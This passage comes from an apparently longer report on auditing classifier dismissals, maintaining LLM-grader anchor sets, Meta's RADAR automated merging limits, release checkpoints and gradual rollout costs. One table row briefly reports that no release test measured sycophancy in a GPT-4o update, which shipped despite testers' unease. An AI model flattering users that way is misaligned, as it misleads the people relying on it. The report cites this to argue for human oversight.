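At $10 a review, 300 rereadings cost $3,000, compared with $70,000 for reading everything. That is cheap enough to repeat every month, and monthly rereadings would soon expose a classifier that dismisses many regressions. But showing that the risk is below the 0.2% threshold takes about 1,500 rereadings that find no regressions. Five monthly audits of 300 that find none can be combined to meet that requirement only if the classifier and the mix of changes have stayed the same for all five months.

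The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every regression they reread. If they catch only half, as reviewers did in the experiments with planted faults, the upper limit for the first row doubles to 2%, or about 140 misses. An audit should therefore be slower and more careful than an ordinary review. The team can measure the auditors' recall by mixing in known regressions without telling them.

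An engineer who reviews the dismissals that look interesting, instead of a random sample, may find more regressions but can't use them to calculate a limit on how many the classifier missed. A team that wants to check payment code more closely can draw a separate random sample of dismissals from it, then calculate one limit for payment code and another for the rest.

### Keeping the anchor set useful

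To keep an anchor set current, a team can add a batch of recent cases at regular intervals and leave the original core unchanged. Some of these cases can come from the audit, in which people have just labelled 300 dismissals. Nearly all of those dismissals will be harmless, so the team should also add confirmed regressions, and keep them separate so that they don't distort estimates of how common regressions are.

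*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of upkeep for a grader of code quality. In each round, the developers ran the grader on items that experts had scored, measured how often and by how much its scores differed from the experts' scores, studied the mismatches and rewrote the prompt. This can improve a grader, but repeated rewriting also fits the prompt to those items. The developers need a second set, never used for rewriting, to check whether the grader has improved on other items.

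Fiedler cites engineering guidance that a team should retest its grader on the same human-labelled set whenever the grader changes. When the product changes, the team also needs labels for some of the new version's outputs.

### What people still have to do

Each of these tasks corresponds to a failure described in this report.

| Task | Documented failure |
|---|---|
| Settling intent that nobody wrote down | Only 31 of ORION's 61 flags involving behaviour that should stay the same were correct |
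| Rereading a sample of dismissals | GPT-5.5 filters dismissed 11 to 18 of 40 confirmed bugs |
| Renewing the anchor set | Graders trained on older models' answers were less accurate on newer models' answers |
| Resolving disagreements | Two researchers gave different answers on 23% of descriptions of how models differ |
| Exploring behaviour that no test covers | No release test measured sycophancy in GPT-4o |
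| Owning the release decision | OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease |

Some of these tasks take little time, such as asking a change's author whether they intended an effect. Exploration is the hardest to plan because nobody knows in advance what to look for.

Someone needs the authority to settle disagreements, and sometimes the rule needs to be clearer. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that correcting a grader's scores worked poorly on measures where human raters were inconsistent, because there was no stable human score to match.

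A classifier can detect that a new version is slightly worse and much faster, but a person has to make the release decision, judging whether users will accept that trade-off and taking responsibility if they don't.

### Deciding alone within limits

Besides reading a change before release, a team can limit the harm it does by running fixed tests, releasing it to a few users first, watching what happens and reversing it if something goes wrong. Where these measures work, it may not matter much if a classifier misses some regressions.

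Meta's RADAR is the largest published example. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. Adams and colleagues describe several layers of limits:

- The change must have a low Diff Risk Score. For changes written by people, only the safest 5% qualify by default. For trusted automated sources, it is the safest 50%.
- A language model must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code, and give a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk disqualifies the change.
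- Changes written by people can't touch certain areas, including code subject to financial reporting rules.
- Each set of instructions for Meta's code-writing agent needs a record of 60 days without a production incident, and it has a daily limit.
- Engineers can pause the automation for any source that causes trouble.

Most of the safe categories cover changes that aren't supposed to alter what the program does. For those, the old version's behaviour is a good oracle, so RADAR largely avoids the problem of determining whether a change in behaviour was intended.

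Developers reverted RADAR's changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR's changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Much of this difference must come from how the changes were selected. In the example where the flagged tenth of changes causes 60% of incidents, that tenth is more than 13 times as risky as the rest before any review. RADAR's advantage may be smaller for reverts because Diff Risk Score mainly predicts incidents. The published evaluation is observational, so it can't show whether people would have caught more. To learn that, Meta would have to send a random half of the eligible changes to reviewers and compare the outcomes. The evaluation does show that a company can merge hundreds of thousands of carefully chosen changes through RADAR without an obvious rise in incidents.

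### Release checkpoints and gradual rollout

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes release checkpoints for applications built on another company's AI model. The application's team writes down what must not break, groups its tests by risk and sets a threshold for each group. A coding assistant might have to pass 95% of its database tests, produce valid formatting every time and cause no security violations. If a new model misses any threshold, the checkpoint blocks it until someone reviews the problem.

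Chishti and colleagues tried the idea on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Results on formatting tasks changed most between models. One database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next, though that could be chance. The researchers set their thresholds by intuition, and so few runs can't support strict thresholds, because a prompt that succeeds five times out of five could still fail 45% of the time.

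A gradual rollout can lower the cost of a missed regression. Suppose a trial on 1% of users cuts that cost from $5,000 to $50. A $10 review is then worthwhile only if the probability of a regression is above 20%. But if the trial reveals only nine in ten regressions, the average cost is 0.9 × $50 + 0.1 × $5,000 = $545, and the threshold falls to 1.8%. In the earlier example, with 10 regressions per 1,000 cases, 0.4% of the cases the classifier dismissed were regressions, so leaving those cases unreviewed would now save money. With 50 regressions per 1,000, the figure was 2.2%, so reviewing the dismissed cases would still be worthwhile.

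This approach therefore depends on how many regressions the trial reveals. If 5% of requests normally fail, detecting a rise to 6% with 80% probability takes about 8,200 requests from users with the change and the same number from users without it. Detecting a rise of 0.16 percentage points, as in the Claude routing fault, would take about 300,000 from each group. Adding users doesn't help if the trial measures the wrong thing, as with the GPT-4o update.

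Reversal also has to undo the harm, and restoring the old code doesn't recover deleted records, recall a payment or make leaked data private again. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that in regulated software, such as systems for clinical trials, a significant shift in behaviour may require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator. Switching back quickly may therefore not be enough. A team that rents its model can switch back only while the supplier still offers the old version.
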